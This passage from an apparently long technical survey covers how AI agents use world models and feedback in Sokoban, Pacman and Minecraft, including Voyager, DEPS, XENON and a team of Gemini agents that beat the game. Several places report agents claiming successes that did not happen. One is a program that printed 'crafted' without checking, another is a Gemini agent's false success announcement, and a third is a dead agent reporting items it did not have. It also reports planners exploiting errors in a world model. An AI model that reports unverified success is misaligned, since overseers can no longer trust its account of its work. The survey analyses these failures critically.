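- In *forward thinking*, it draws two whole plans from the same position and picks the better one.

Comparing whole plans helps when a mistake shows up late. In one Pacman example, the nearer food looks safe because the ghost is still far away, but after eating it Pacman can't reach the rest of the food without being caught. This problem is visible only when the plan is drawn to the end.

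The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method described earlier for training on tests. The model plans a complete solution without any real observation, the harness executes it, and the reward is 1 if the puzzle is solved and 0 otherwise. The updates change only how the model writes text, while the pictures stay in the context as evidence.

The main result comes from the first stage alone. After training on two-box puzzles, Agima solved 40% of four-box puzzles when given a real observation every five moves. A model trained from the same base on the same tasks, but without pictures, solved 2%.

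The other two patterns were tested without real observations during the puzzle. On two-box puzzles with delayed traps, forward thinking raised the success rate from 22% to 60%, but with four boxes it made little difference (27% without it, 24% with it). Branching helped most on four-box puzzles with several tempting moves, where it raised the success rate from 22% to 32%.

Reinforcement learning on three-box puzzles then raised the success rate across four harder test sets from 30% to 41% for the forward-thinking model and from 30% to 50% for the branching one. Both models imagined fewer moves than before. The forward-thinking model had previously committed to two plans from the outset, but now it made one, judged it, and made another only if it predicted that the first would fail. At least 95% of these rejected plans failed when the researchers executed them in the real game.

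Its approvals were much less reliable. By the end of training, the model went ahead with its first plan on about 69% of the puzzles but solved only 41% of all puzzles, so at least two in five of the first plans it accepted must have failed. These are a new kind of false pass, because the same model made the drawing and judged it.

### What the imagined pictures contribute

The researchers checked whether Agima uses its drawings by replacing them during the test and changing nothing else. The table gives success rates in percent when the agent gets a real observation every five moves. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block onto an outline.

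| What stood in place of the imagined pictures | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own predictions | 40 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Blank grey images | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| The latest real picture, now out of date | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| True pictures of each result | 43 | 81 | 69 | 47 |
| Nothing (a model trained without pictures) | 2 | 1 | 23 | 1 |

The content of the pictures matters, because a grey image takes up the same space in the context and is useless. But the fall from 40% to 1% doesn't measure what pictures add to planning. Agima was trained on examples in which a correct picture followed every move, so it didn't need to learn another way of tracking the board, and a grey image is unlike anything in those examples. In mazes, Agima solved 8% with blank images, while the model that never had pictures solved 23%. Comparing Agima with that second model is fairer,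 and shows that pictures add 17 points in mazes and 38 in Sokoban.

The row of true pictures shows how much perfect predictions could help. In Sokoban, the true pictures raised the success rate by only 3 points, so most of the remaining failures came from bad moves on correctly drawn boards. In Pacman, they more than doubled the success rate, probably because the model has to predict the ghost's move as well as its own. No real agent could have these pictures, since they amount to feedback from the environment after every action. They brought Agima close to the 47% in Sokoban and 84% in Pacman that it reached with real feedback after every move.

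### How errors build up

If each predicted step has a 0.95 probability of being right, independently of the others, the probability that every step is right is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 for five steps and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 for twenty. Agima's success rates also fall as real observations become less frequent.

| Moves between real observations | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 84 | 62 | 42 |
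| 3 | 53 | 38 | 59 | 24 |
| 5 | 40 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | 7 | 21 | 9 |
| No real observation after the first | 19 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The decline doesn't follow the simple formula. In a 30-move game of Pacman, an agent that gets a real picture every three moves chooses 20 moves from imagined boards, and an agent that gets only the first real picture chooses 29. If errors were independent and each one fatal, the chance of avoiding them all would fall only from 36% to 23%, but Agima's success fell from 38% to 6%. One likely reason is that errors are not independent. A ghost drawn in the wrong square will also be in the wrong square in the next picture, unless a real observation corrects it. Long plans may also be harder for the model, however accurate its pictures are.

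GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model used with no special training and no pictures, was much less sensitive to how long it went without a real observation. It solved 20% of the Sokoban puzzles with a real observation every five moves and 21% with none after the first. In mazes with no observations after the first, it solved 36%, compared with 3% for Agima. It may have been tracking the board in words.

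### Pictures or words

Agima's comparison models predicted only moves and did not write down where the boxes would be. The 40% and 2% results therefore show that predicting the board helps, but not whether a picture is the best way to predict it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, tested this by training versions of the same base model, BAGEL, that drew each new situation, described it in text, or reasoned without stating it. Drawing gave clear gains in four kinds of task: unfolding a sheet of paper with holes in it, following a bouncing ball, tracking objects as they are added and moved, and working out how a stack of cubes looks from another side. It also helped with some questions about photographs of rooms, but gave no notable benefit in mazes or Sokoban.

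Their theory offers an explanation. Let s be the true state of the world, o the imagined observations and r the next step of reasoning. Leaving out the terms for earlier reasoning, the amount by which o can reduce uncertainty about r is at most

min( I(o; s), I(r; s) )

where I is mutual information, the measure used earlier for error messages. The first term is what the observations reveal about the state, and the second is how much of the state the next step needs. A Sokoban board comes down to a few coordinates, which text can state completely. A picture adds detail the next move doesn't need and more places to make a mistake. The outline of a half-unfolded sheet of paper is much harder to put into words.

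The details of the experiments fit this account. On paper folding, the drawing model matched the describing one with less than a quarter of the training examples. On the cube stacks, Wu and colleagues compared the intermediate views with the true ones. More than half of the drawn views had the right shape, while the written ones were almost always wrong at the harder sizes. In mazes, the model that stated nothing did slightly best. Small networks trained to read its internal activations could recover the player's position almost perfectly, so it was tracking the maze without writing anything down. (For the bouncing ball and the moving objects there was no text-description version, because the coordinates were too hard for the model to write accurately. Those two results compare drawing only with reasoning that states nothing.)

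Another study of grid navigation also found that text worked better than images. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) trained models to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes, on maps of up to 6 by 6 squares. A model that received the map as coordinates, and wrote out both its reasoning and the new coordinates after each move, solved 92% of larger maps, from 7 by 7 to 10 by 10. Models that received the map as an image did consistently worse. The experiments varied the input and the written reasoning but did not let models draw, so they are only indirect evidence about Agima. Still, it would be sensible to compare Agima with a text version on grid puzzles.

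Robots face more problems that are hard to put into words, such as whether a bowl will fit in a nearly full fridge. Jin, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained *APIVOT*, a planner for simulated kitchen tasks that reasons in text and adds a "visual thought" where space is tight. This thought is a block of internal activations, with no visible picture, trained to resemble an encoding of the scene as it will look after the next subgoal. APIVOT succeeded on 42% of tasks, compared with 24% for a version trained on text reasoning alone. Its lead over the best rival system grew from 7 percentage points in roomy scenes to 17 in crowded ones.

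The text-only version also was not trained on pictures of future scenes, so part of the 18-point gap may come from that training rather than from the visual thoughts themselves. The test of when to use visual thoughts is easier to interpret. Using them only where they seemed useful achieved 91% of the success rate of using them at every step, with 39% fewer tokens. APIVOT used none for steps such as opening a door, and used them for about half of the steps where it identified a lack of space.

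### When agents have a good forecast and misuse it

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that, unlike Agima and APIVOT, had not learned to use predictions. The models could consult a simulator in four interactive tasks, including Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were always right. At each step, the agent chose an action and whether to take it in the real environment or only in the copy.

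Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for two, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its average success fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks, and its average rose from 47% to 48%, with a larger gain on the frozen lake task, from 77% to 89%. Making every agent simulate before acting lowered average success on all four tasks.

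Part of the loss may come from the setup. In the published procedure, a simulated action counts toward the agent's step limit, so an agent that checks everything may run out of steps before it finishes. But Qian and colleagues also found agents getting stuck in loops of replanning or misreading what the simulator returned. On questions about pictures, where a video generator made the forecasts, agents tended to ask it to confirm a single guess, and it could produce a plausible scene to match even a wrong one. The researchers suggest simulating several competing guesses and comparing them, which is close to what forward thinking does.

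### World models written as programs

A language model can also write the world model as a program. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked a language model for a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over. Ordinary search software plans by calling this function, and each call is between ten thousand and a million times faster than asking a language model for the prediction.

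Recorded play serves as the test suite. For N recorded steps, the accuracy of the program is

A = (1/N) Σ ⅓ (state right + reward right + ending right)

where each term in the brackets is 1 or 0. The language model repairs the program much as a coding agent would. If the program predicts a step wrongly, the model gets that step with the true outcome beside it. A search procedure decides which version of the program to work on next. Ten recorded episodes were enough for most environments.

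With GPT-4 Turbo, the programs' predictions were 91% accurate on average in environments with a fixed menu of actions. A planner using the programs achieved 81% of the improvement over random play that it achieved using the real environment. In environments with continuous actions, mostly physics simulations, accuracy was 40% and the planner achieved 26% of the improvement it achieved using the real environment.

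A program that predicts most steps correctly can still be of little use for planning. In a simplified game about fighting monsters, a program that was 71% accurate earned a planning score of 31%, and a rival method's program that was 64% accurate did no better than random play. Only a perfectly accurate program scored 100%. Dainese and colleagues explain that wins are rare in the recorded play, so a program can get nearly every step right and still fail to recognise a win.

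A planner can also seek out the errors. Here is a program for Sokoban with one rule missing:

```python
def step(player, boxes, walls, move):
    ahead = (player[0] + move[0], player[1] + move[1])
    if ahead in walls:
        return player, boxes
    if ahead in boxes:
        beyond = (ahead[0] + move[0], ahead[1] + move[1])
        if beyond in walls:
            return player, boxes
        boxes = (boxes - {ahead}) | {beyond}
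    return ahead, boxes
```

The program never checks whether a second box blocks the push, but it still matches every recorded game if nobody tried such a push in them. In the real game, neither box would move. In the program, the two boxes merge, which leaves one fewer to place, so a planner looking for the shortest solution may well choose this move.

The method assumes that the whole state is visible and that an action always has the same result. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, compares it with the alternatives. Models that learn from data can match the environment closely but are hard to verify. A language model prompted to predict results is quick to set up but tends to make things up. Programs are easy to check and reuse, but each new environment needs its own.

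More recent systems combine programs with pictures. *Mind-Studio* (2026) uses a program to forecast an Atari game several steps ahead and compares the rendered forecasts with the real game pixel by pixel. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the state of a world in code and a video model draws it. This should prevent some of the drift seen in Agima, because the program keeps an object's position even if one frame shows it wrongly.

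*CWM* (2025) uses a similar name for a different idea, a language model trained on records of Python programs running so that it can predict what code will do without executing it. An agent with an interpreter can usually get the exact answer quickly by running the code, so prediction is more useful when a program is slow or would change something the agent can't restore.

### Language models in place of tools and websites

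Reinforcement learning can require many tool calls, and real tools may be slow, charge for each call or send real emails. Some developers therefore train agents on simulated tool responses first and use real tools later. *GTM* (2025) presents a 1.5-billion-parameter model that imitates many tools. It takes a tool's description and the agent's request, and generates a plausible reply faster than the real tool would.

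*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) prompts a model to simulate the agent's environment. The model first checks the format of the agent's request and returns an error if the request is malformed. If a reference conversation contains the result, the model copies it. Otherwise it must "generate reasonable results".

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses one free 8-billion-parameter model to invent the tasks, simulate the user, write the tools' replies and grade the agent. The paper reports that training this way can beat training on realistic data.

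An agent can learn when to call a tool and how to fill in its arguments even if a simulator makes up the replies. It is less likely to learn how a particular booking system behaves when a seat sells out between the search and the payment, unless the simulator happens to invent that case and gets it right. When the same model writes the replies and grades the agent's work, it may also reward the agent for sharing its mistakes. Li and colleagues note that researchers have studied the correctness of simulated environments much more than their fidelity, so it is hard to tell in advance which skills will carry over to real systems.

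Code can make simulated websites more reliable. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes Web World Models, in which ordinary web code stores the site's state and a language model writes the content. If an agent buys the last item in a simulated shop, the code can set the stock to zero, so the language model doesn't have to keep track of the purchase when it writes later pages.

### Practising Minecraft in a learned model

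Dreamer 4 offers a clearer test of transfer, because its training took place entirely in a learned model and its evaluation in the real game. It is not a language model. It sees the screen of Minecraft and moves the mouse and presses keys. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it in three steps:

1. A world model learned to predict the next frames from 2,541 hours of recorded human play.
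2. The agent learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, and the model learned to predict when a task had succeeded.
3. The agent practised inside the world model, with predicted frames as its observations and predicted success as its reward.

A penalty in the third step kept the agent close to human play. The penalty should also limit how far the agent can exploit errors in the world model, as the planner that merges two boxes does.

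The researchers then ran 1,000 hour-long episodes in real Minecraft. The agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3, which only imitated the recorded players, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Comparing Dreamer 4 before and after the third step is more informative. Practice in imagination made the agent more successful and faster in the real game, and it helped most with the hardest items.

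The world model needed mouse and keyboard records for only a small part of its training video. When it had them for 100 of the 2,541 hours and learned from video alone for the rest, it achieved 85% of the benefit of having all the records on one measure of picture accuracy and all of the benefit on another.

Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the world model. The player completed 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. That earlier model tended to add large structures nobody had built. But the new model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, while an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Items in the imagined inventory also sometimes changed on their own.

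An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned by playing the real game, and every copy found a diamond within 100 million steps. A physical robot usually can't practise that much. But playing the real game spared the agent the mistakes that come from practising with an unreliable imagined inventory. An agent trained that way may learn to count on iron it doesn't have, and only feedback from the real game can correct it.

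## Text reports and program errors from Minecraft

Minecraft takes place in a randomly generated world of blocks. Players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them gather harder materials. An iron pickaxe, for example, takes three iron ingots and two sticks. The player needs a stone pickaxe to mine the iron ore and a furnace, built from eight blocks of cobblestone, to smelt it into ingots. MineDojo, a research platform built on the game, offers thousands of tasks, including fighting the Ender Dragon, whose defeat counts as finishing the game.

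These dependencies make the game useful for studying long plans, because one missing item blocks everything that needs it. In *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, Wang, Cai and colleagues counted at least 13 steps to get a diamond, which must be done in the right order. A first plan of that length will usually contain a mistake, which the agent has to find by playing.

Language-model agents often play Minecraft through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library that controls a player. A program can use it to read the player's position, health, inventory and surroundings. It can also make the player walk somewhere, dig, place blocks, craft items and fight. A plugin plans routes around obstacles. Mineflayer doesn't include a strategy, so the model has to decide what to do and in what order.

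Mineflayer gives programs exact information about the game, including some that a human player wouldn't have, such as the location of ore behind solid rock. But the agent reads only what its program prints or what the harness adds. If neither reports the player's health, the agent may not learn that a monster is attacking until the player is dead.

### One failed attempt

Suppose an agent has to make an iron pickaxe. It has one iron ingot, two sticks, some coal and a stone pickaxe, and it is standing beside a crafting table and a furnace. It runs this program:

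```js
async function craftIronPickaxe(bot) {
  await craftItem(bot, "iron_pickaxe", 1);
  bot.chat("Iron pickaxe crafted.");
}
```

In the style of Voyager, an agent from 2023, the game's chat log would then contain two lines:

`I cannot make iron_pickaxe because I need: 2 more iron_ingot`

`Iron pickaxe crafted.`

The second line is false, since the inventory still contains one ingot and no pickaxe. Voyager's helper functions, such as `craftItem`, catch many failures so that a program can continue, and this program prints a success message without checking whether it succeeded.

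The first line is a diagnosis, since it names the missing item and the quantity. It doesn't come from Minecraft itself. Voyager's developers wrote such messages into the helper functions, and without them the agent would have to compare its inventory with the recipe. Here the model can use the message directly:

```js
async function craftIronPickaxe(bot) {
  const ingots = bot.inventory.count(mcData.itemsByName.iron_ingot.id);
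  if (ingots < 3) {
    await mineBlock(bot, "iron_ore", 3 - ingots);
    await smeltItem(bot, "raw_iron", "coal", 3 - ingots);
  }
  await craftItem(bot, "iron_pickaxe", 1);
}
```

This version will still fail if there is no iron ore within 32 blocks, the limit of the helper's search. The model would then have to add an exploration step. Unlike a coding agent that reruns a test, it can't start each attempt from the same state. Any ore it has mined is in the inventory, night may have fallen, and the player may have died.

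Some failures produce a program error instead. In one of Voyager's examples, GPT-4 tried to craft an axe from acacia wood and got the error "No item named acacia axe". Minecraft has the same wooden axe for every type of wood, and GPT-4 corrected the program accordingly. A misspelled name would produce the same error, so the model has to work out whether the item doesn't exist or the program has its name wrong.

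### Voyager's three signals

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, built their agent around GPT-4. Its goal was to discover as many different things as possible. One prompt, the *curriculum*, has GPT-4 propose a task that suits the player's current situation. The agent then works on the task for up to four rounds:

1. The harness retrieves five stored programs that are likely to be relevant.
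2. GPT-4 writes a program. From the second round on, its context includes the previous program and the feedback on it.
3. The harness runs the program and collects the chat log, any program error and the player's new state.
4. A second GPT-4 prompt, the *critic*, reads the task and the player's state and decides whether the task is complete. If not, it suggests what to do.
5. If the critic accepts the result, the harness stores the program in a *skill library* and asks for a new task. After four rejections it records the task as failed, and the curriculum can propose it again later.

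The chat log and the program errors come from running the program. The critic's verdict is a model's judgment, but it is based on an accurate report of what the player has.

That report often contains only indirect evidence. The critic's instructions include worked examples in which rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the player killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar as proof that the player ate. Both rules allow false passes, because the flesh may be left over from an earlier fight and the player may not have been hungry. Wang and colleagues also report the opposite mistake, in which the critic sometimes failed to recognise that string meant the player had killed a spider.

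Voyager's critic couldn't see the screen, so the curriculum's instructions ruled out tasks that needed visual confirmation, including all building, planting and trading. Voyager could build a house when people looked at the screen and acted as the critic.

In its main test, Voyager found 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting. The researchers then removed one component at a time. Removing the critic reduced the number of items by 73%. Removing the chat log or the program errors also reduced it, but those results are plotted as curves, without numbers in the text. The paper calls the critic the most important of the three signals.

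The 73% fall may have been due more to the agent not knowing when to stop than to losing the critic's advice. Without a critic, the agent wrote four programs for every task, even if the first one had worked, so it could attempt only 40 tasks in 160 rounds. It presumably also couldn't tell which programs were worth storing. A critic that returned only success or failure might have recovered much of the loss, but the researchers didn't test one.

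Feedback also helped little without a sensible choice of tasks. Replacing the curriculum with a random order of items reduced the number of discoveries by 93%, more than removing the critic did. The researchers also adapted Reflexion, a method in which a model writes itself advice after a failure, and gave it all three signals but no curriculum. Its only task was to explore and collect as many items as possible, a goal with no end point against which to check success. It found five items in each of three trials and never made a wooden tool.

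### Storing programs that worked

The skill library lets Voyager keep what it has learned after the feedback has left the context. To test it, the researchers put the player in a new world with an empty inventory. With the library, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three trials, after an average of 19 rounds. Without it, Voyager succeeded in two of three and took 36 rounds.

A stored program has passed its check only once, in one situation, so it may still contain a fault. One of the paper's own examples does. The program is supposed to turn a log into planks, and to mine a log first if the player has none:

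```js
const logInInventory = logNames.find(logName => bot.inventory.count(
  mcData.itemsByName[logName].id) > 0);
if (!logInInventory) {
  await mineWoodLog(bot);
}
const logIndex = logNames.indexOf(logInInventory);
const plankName = plankNames[logIndex];
```

If the player has no logs, `logInInventory` is undefined. The program mines a log but never updates the variable, so `plankName` is also undefined and the program can't craft planks. The critic probably accepted this program after a run in which the player already had a log. This is a false pass like those of the median function, but it is more harmful because later programs may call the faulty one from the library.

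### Describing and explaining a failure

DEPS, the system in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, puts an explicit diagnosis between the failure and the new plan. (Its lead author is a different Wang from Voyager's.) The language model plans in subgoals such as "mine three iron ore", and a separate controller tries to carry them out from the screen image. When the controller fails, three steps follow:

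1. The *descriptor*, which is ordinary software, turns the game's data into a short text listing the subgoals that succeeded, the one that failed and the player's inventory.
2. The language model explains the failure.
3. The same model writes a new plan with the description and the explanation in its context.

If d is the description, e the explanation, p the prompt and P the plan, the update at step t is

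pₜ = (pₜ₋₁, dₜ, eₜ), then Pₜ = LM(pₜ)

so earlier failures stay in the prompt. In the paper's diamond example, the initial plan fails when the player tries to mine iron ore with a wooden pickaxe. The model explains that iron needs a stone pickaxe and adds one to the plan. The player then gets the ore but can't smelt it, and the model adds the missing furnace.

The description is external feedback, but the model produces the explanation from its own knowledge. For example, the game's data show that the player had a wooden pickaxe and no iron, and the model must supply the rule that mining iron requires a stone pickaxe. If the model's knowledge is wrong, the new plan will be wrong too.

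Wang and colleagues tested DEPS on 71 tasks with Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, and ran each task 30 times. The table shows success rates in percent for some task groups, by how many times the model could revise its plan. In the last column, revisions were limited only by the length of the game and of the model's context, which allowed seven or eight.

| Task group | No revision | 1 | 3 | 5 | No fixed limit |
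|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic items | 28.6 | 50.6 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Food | 15.1 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 62.4 |
| Iron items | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Performance on the basic tasks stopped improving after five revisions, while most of the improvement on the iron tasks came later. This may be because each failure reveals only the next missing item, so a plan that omits six items may need six failures before it is complete.

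The table doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of extra attempts. That would require a version that was told only that it had failed and could revise as often. The closest comparison is with Code as Policies, an earlier planner that used the same Codex model and, according to Wang and colleagues, a success detector. It averaged 25.8% across all tasks. DEPS averaged 39.4% without its *selector*, a trained component that picks the subgoal that is quickest to reach, and 48.6% with it. The prompts also differed, so the explanations may not account for the whole gap.

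Much of the remaining failure came from carrying out plans rather than making them. In a text-only version of the game, where every valid action succeeds, DEPS obtained a diamond in 50% of runs and iron items in 70%. In the full game, where the controller can fail to find the ore however good the explanation is, the figures were 0.6% and 12.6%.

### Correcting wrong recipes with an algorithm

Telling a model about its repeated failures doesn't always correct its mistakes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, give examples from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. They told the model that it had failed many times to get an item and listed the materials it had been carrying, but its answer still listed those materials as required. When it had chosen the wrong action, such as mining something that players have to craft, it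 chose the same action again.

The agent, XENON, therefore stores beliefs in two data structures and revises them with an algorithm instead of the language model.

The *dependency graph* records the agent's current estimate of which items, and how many of each, it needs to make another item. The first version comes from the language model and three plans written by people. Whenever the agent obtains a new item, the algorithm replaces the estimate for that item with the materials the game actually used up.

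The *action memory* counts the successes S and failures F of each action for each item. There are only three actions: mine, craft and smelt. The algorithm rules out an action for an item when

F ≥ S + 2

so an action that has never worked gets two tries. This tolerance matters because a valid action can fail when the controller is clumsy. The algorithm removes ruled-out actions from the list that the model chooses from, which makes it impossible to repeat them. Once it has ruled out all three, it concludes that the materials must be wrong, clears the counts and revises the graph.

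To revise the graph, the algorithm looks for items with similar names that the agent has already obtained and copies their materials. It requires two of each material after the first revision, four after the second and six after the third. If the item still can't be made, the algorithm treats it as possibly imaginary, since language models sometimes invent items. It removes the item from the requirements of everything else and sets the item's own requirements to eight of every known resource.

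Suppose the model believes that a golden pickaxe takes iron ingots. Crafting, mining and smelting each fail twice, so the algorithm revises the recipe. The most similar items might be a golden sword and an iron pickaxe, which suggest gold ingots, iron ingots and sticks. The agent fails up to six more times with two of each, because the pickaxe takes three gold ingots. It succeeds with four of each, and the algorithm records the three gold ingots and two sticks that the game uses.

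A single message in Voyager's format would have named the missing gold. XENON received no such messages, because Lee and colleagues told their agents only whether each subgoal had succeeded. Their experiments therefore show how persistently a small model can repeat a mistake when it is told only that it failed, but not whether it would still do so after a message that named the right materials.

The researchers measured how many of 67 goal items had a completely correct list of requirements after 400 episodes. XENON got about 90% right using Mineflayer and about 60% using a weaker controller that works from the screen. An agent whose language model revised the beliefs itself got about 40% right with either controller, the same as an agent that never revised its recipes.

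They also changed the rules in a text version of the game, so that some of the model's knowledge was wrong. The table gives the percentage of requirement lists that were correct under different ways of correcting beliefs about materials and actions.

| Materials corrected by | Actions corrected by | Normal rules | Changed materials | Changed actions | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
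| Algorithm | Language model | 93 | 93 | 12 | 12 |
| Algorithm | Nothing | 84 | 84 | 12 | 12 |
| Language model | Algorithm | 57 | 30 | 57 | 29 |
| Nothing | Algorithm | 53 | 13 | 53 | 13 |

Under normal rules, the language model corrected actions nearly as well as the algorithm did. When the actions changed, it did no better than an agent that never corrected them. It learned something about changed materials (30% compared with 13%), but far less than the algorithm did.

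XENON also played better when its knowledge was more accurate. With the screen-based controller, it obtained the goal item in 54% of attempts using the graph it had learned and in 79% using the true graph. Optimus-1, an earlier agent, succeeded in 34% of attempts with the same language model and the true graph.

XENON's method depends on the controller, because the agent can correct a recipe only if it can gather the materials for another guess. The screen-based controller couldn't collect eight of every resource, so XENON never learned the recipes for items made with redstone, the game's equivalent of electrical wiring. It made none of these items using its learned graph, compared with 75% using the true graph. With Mineflayer instead, it learned five of the six recipes.

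### Four agents against the Ender Dragon

Much newer models can play Minecraft through Mineflayer without a curriculum, a skill library or a correction algorithm written for the game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon into a new world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon. The agents defeated it in 27 hours and 14 minutes. They wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times, or roughly once every 11 minutes per player.

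Each player was a general-purpose coding agent that wrote a short JavaScript program, ran it through Mineflayer, read the text that came back and then wrote the next program. It received no pictures. Half of the programs finished within 33.5 seconds. The agents talked through the game's chat and kept shared notes. Their general instructions were to verify the result of each action, build reusable tools and record lessons, but included no advice about Minecraft.

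To reach the dragon, players have to collect materials in the Nether, a dangerous second world, and craft them into Eyes of Ender. A thrown eye flies towards an underground stronghold, where twelve eyes open a portal to the End, the dragon's world. The four players (janesick, auratian, gyldenia and bulicame) reached the Nether in under two hours and opened the portal to the End after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

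The team found the stronghold with a program written by janesick. The program threw an eye of ender, which flies towards a stronghold, and recorded its position every 50 milliseconds. It then calculated where the eye's line of flight crossed that of an eye thrown earlier from another place. The lines crossed 1.3 kilometres from the team's village, and the portal room was 43 metres from that point. An agent that writes its own programs can get feedback that nobody built into the harness.

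The agents also turned many failures into lasting notes and tools. Nineteen minutes in, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items. All four players used a helper function to work around it, and the function appears in 655 programs, nearly a quarter of the total. Another tool, which stops code left running by a program that has timed out, appears in 1,519.

Deaths did more harm than in Voyager's experiments, where a dead player kept its inventory. When auratian drowned with all twelve eyes, the team had minutes to recover them before they vanished. Both auratian and janesick sent bulicame the location and the deadline, and bulicame picked up the eyes with two and a half minutes left. After a Ghast, a flying monster that shoots fireballs, destroyed some dropped items, auratian posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later janesick posted the cause and a fix.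 In the End, the agents wrote rules such as never waiting on the arrival platform and approaching the dragon only when it perches. There was no comparison run without these notes, so it is hard to tell how many deaths they prevented.

### Accurate reports and a late explanation

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* points out that about half the run was spent on the dragon, which killed the players 69 times. Ten crystals on tall pillars heal the dragon, so damaging it achieves little while they remain. About 21 hours into the run, nearly eight hours after the team had opened the portal, auratian pointed out that the crystals were restoring the dragon to full health. It also worked out that stacking dirt beside each pillar would let the team reach them. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and 40 minutes, and killed the dragon 39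 minutes later.

The delay probably occurred because the dragon's health reading returned to its maximum without any explanation. The message about the iron pickaxe includes the reason for the failure, but here an agent had to ask why the number kept rising and connect it with the healing crystals. Inaccurate feedback didn't cause the delay, since the agents could inspect the dragon's internal state through Mineflayer, including a number for its current phase of behavior. A lack of knowledge probably didn't cause it either, because Gemini had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training and the crystals are a well-known part of the fight.

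Some false reports came from the agents' own programs. In one case, auratian's program announced a success that had not happened. Two minutes later, auratian withdrew the claim and blamed "an unguarded script branch", the same fault as in the iron pickaxe program above. The message had appeared in the game's chat like a real result, but the model had written it before anything happened. In another case, janesick burned to death and one second later reported coming back with twelve portions of blaze powder, one of the materials for the eyes. Less than three minutes later, gyldenia noticed the contradiction.

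Both corrections came quickly because other evidence was available. A safer program would read the inventory after the action and print the contents. The game server recorded the final victory in its own log, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on any agent's report.

### The claim to be first, and the limits of the run

Faldor and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this was the first time AI agents had completed Minecraft autonomously from start to finish. They add that they used only the standard Mineflayer library, with no preselected world and no other human-written, game-specific tools. *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) quotes the first statement under its headline but omits these conditions.

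The claim depends on its conditions, because the paper cites an earlier victory by a project called Mine AI MCP. On September 15, 2026, a single Claude Opus 5 agent defeated the dragon using 37 high-level Minecraft tools. It played on Normal difficulty, where monsters do more damage than on the Easy setting that the Gemini team used. The Gemini paper appeared about a month later and doesn't give the date of its own run. It also cites a second project that killed the dragon on Peaceful difficulty, in a world chosen for fast play.

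The Gemini run may well be the first completion of Minecraft by agents that wrote all their own game programs in a random world, but it can't safely be called the first by AI. The distinction matters because a high-level tool contains its developers' knowledge of how to do something, and may return a helpful message when it fails. The Gemini agents had to write such tools themselves, and 42 of their helper functions stayed available from one program to the next.

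The paper reports other limits. On Easy difficulty, hunger can't kill a player. The server restarted six times, and 22% of the programs ended in an error. The researchers describe only one run. It was the first they launched, so they didn't select it from many failures, but a setup with a 5% success rate could still succeed on its first try. The tokens cost about $520 at an introductory price, or twice that at the standard one, so repeating the run a few times would be affordable.

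The agents also had a web search tool. The paper found no mention of web sources in their programs, their chat or the report of a fifth agent that observed the game, but it doesn't give the number of searches. Reading a guide would not have broken the game's rules, though it would make the agents' solution to the crystals less impressive.

Mineflayer probably gave the agents their biggest advantage by reporting exactly which blocks and creatures were nearby, even behind rock. The pathfinding plugin also handled most of the walking. Dreamer 4, which worked only from the screen, rarely found diamonds in its hour-long episodes, while the Gemini team found them within two hours. The two systems differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but Faldor and colleagues agree that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

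## Screen images from games, and the step to physical robots

The four Gemini agents that beat Minecraft received the game's state as text from Mineflayer and never saw the screen. An agent that gets only screen images has to work out most of that state itself. It must recognise objects, judge their distance, remember what is no longer in view, and decide from a picture whether its last action worked.

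Distance quickly becomes harder to estimate from an image as objects get farther away. If the image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 100 degrees horizontally, a block one metre wide and d metres ahead appears about 537/d pixels wide. At 5 metres it is 107 pixels wide and at 6 metres it is 90, so the two distances are easy to tell apart. At 20 and 21 metres it is 27 and 26 pixels wide, and an error of one pixel changes the estimate by about three quarters of a metre.

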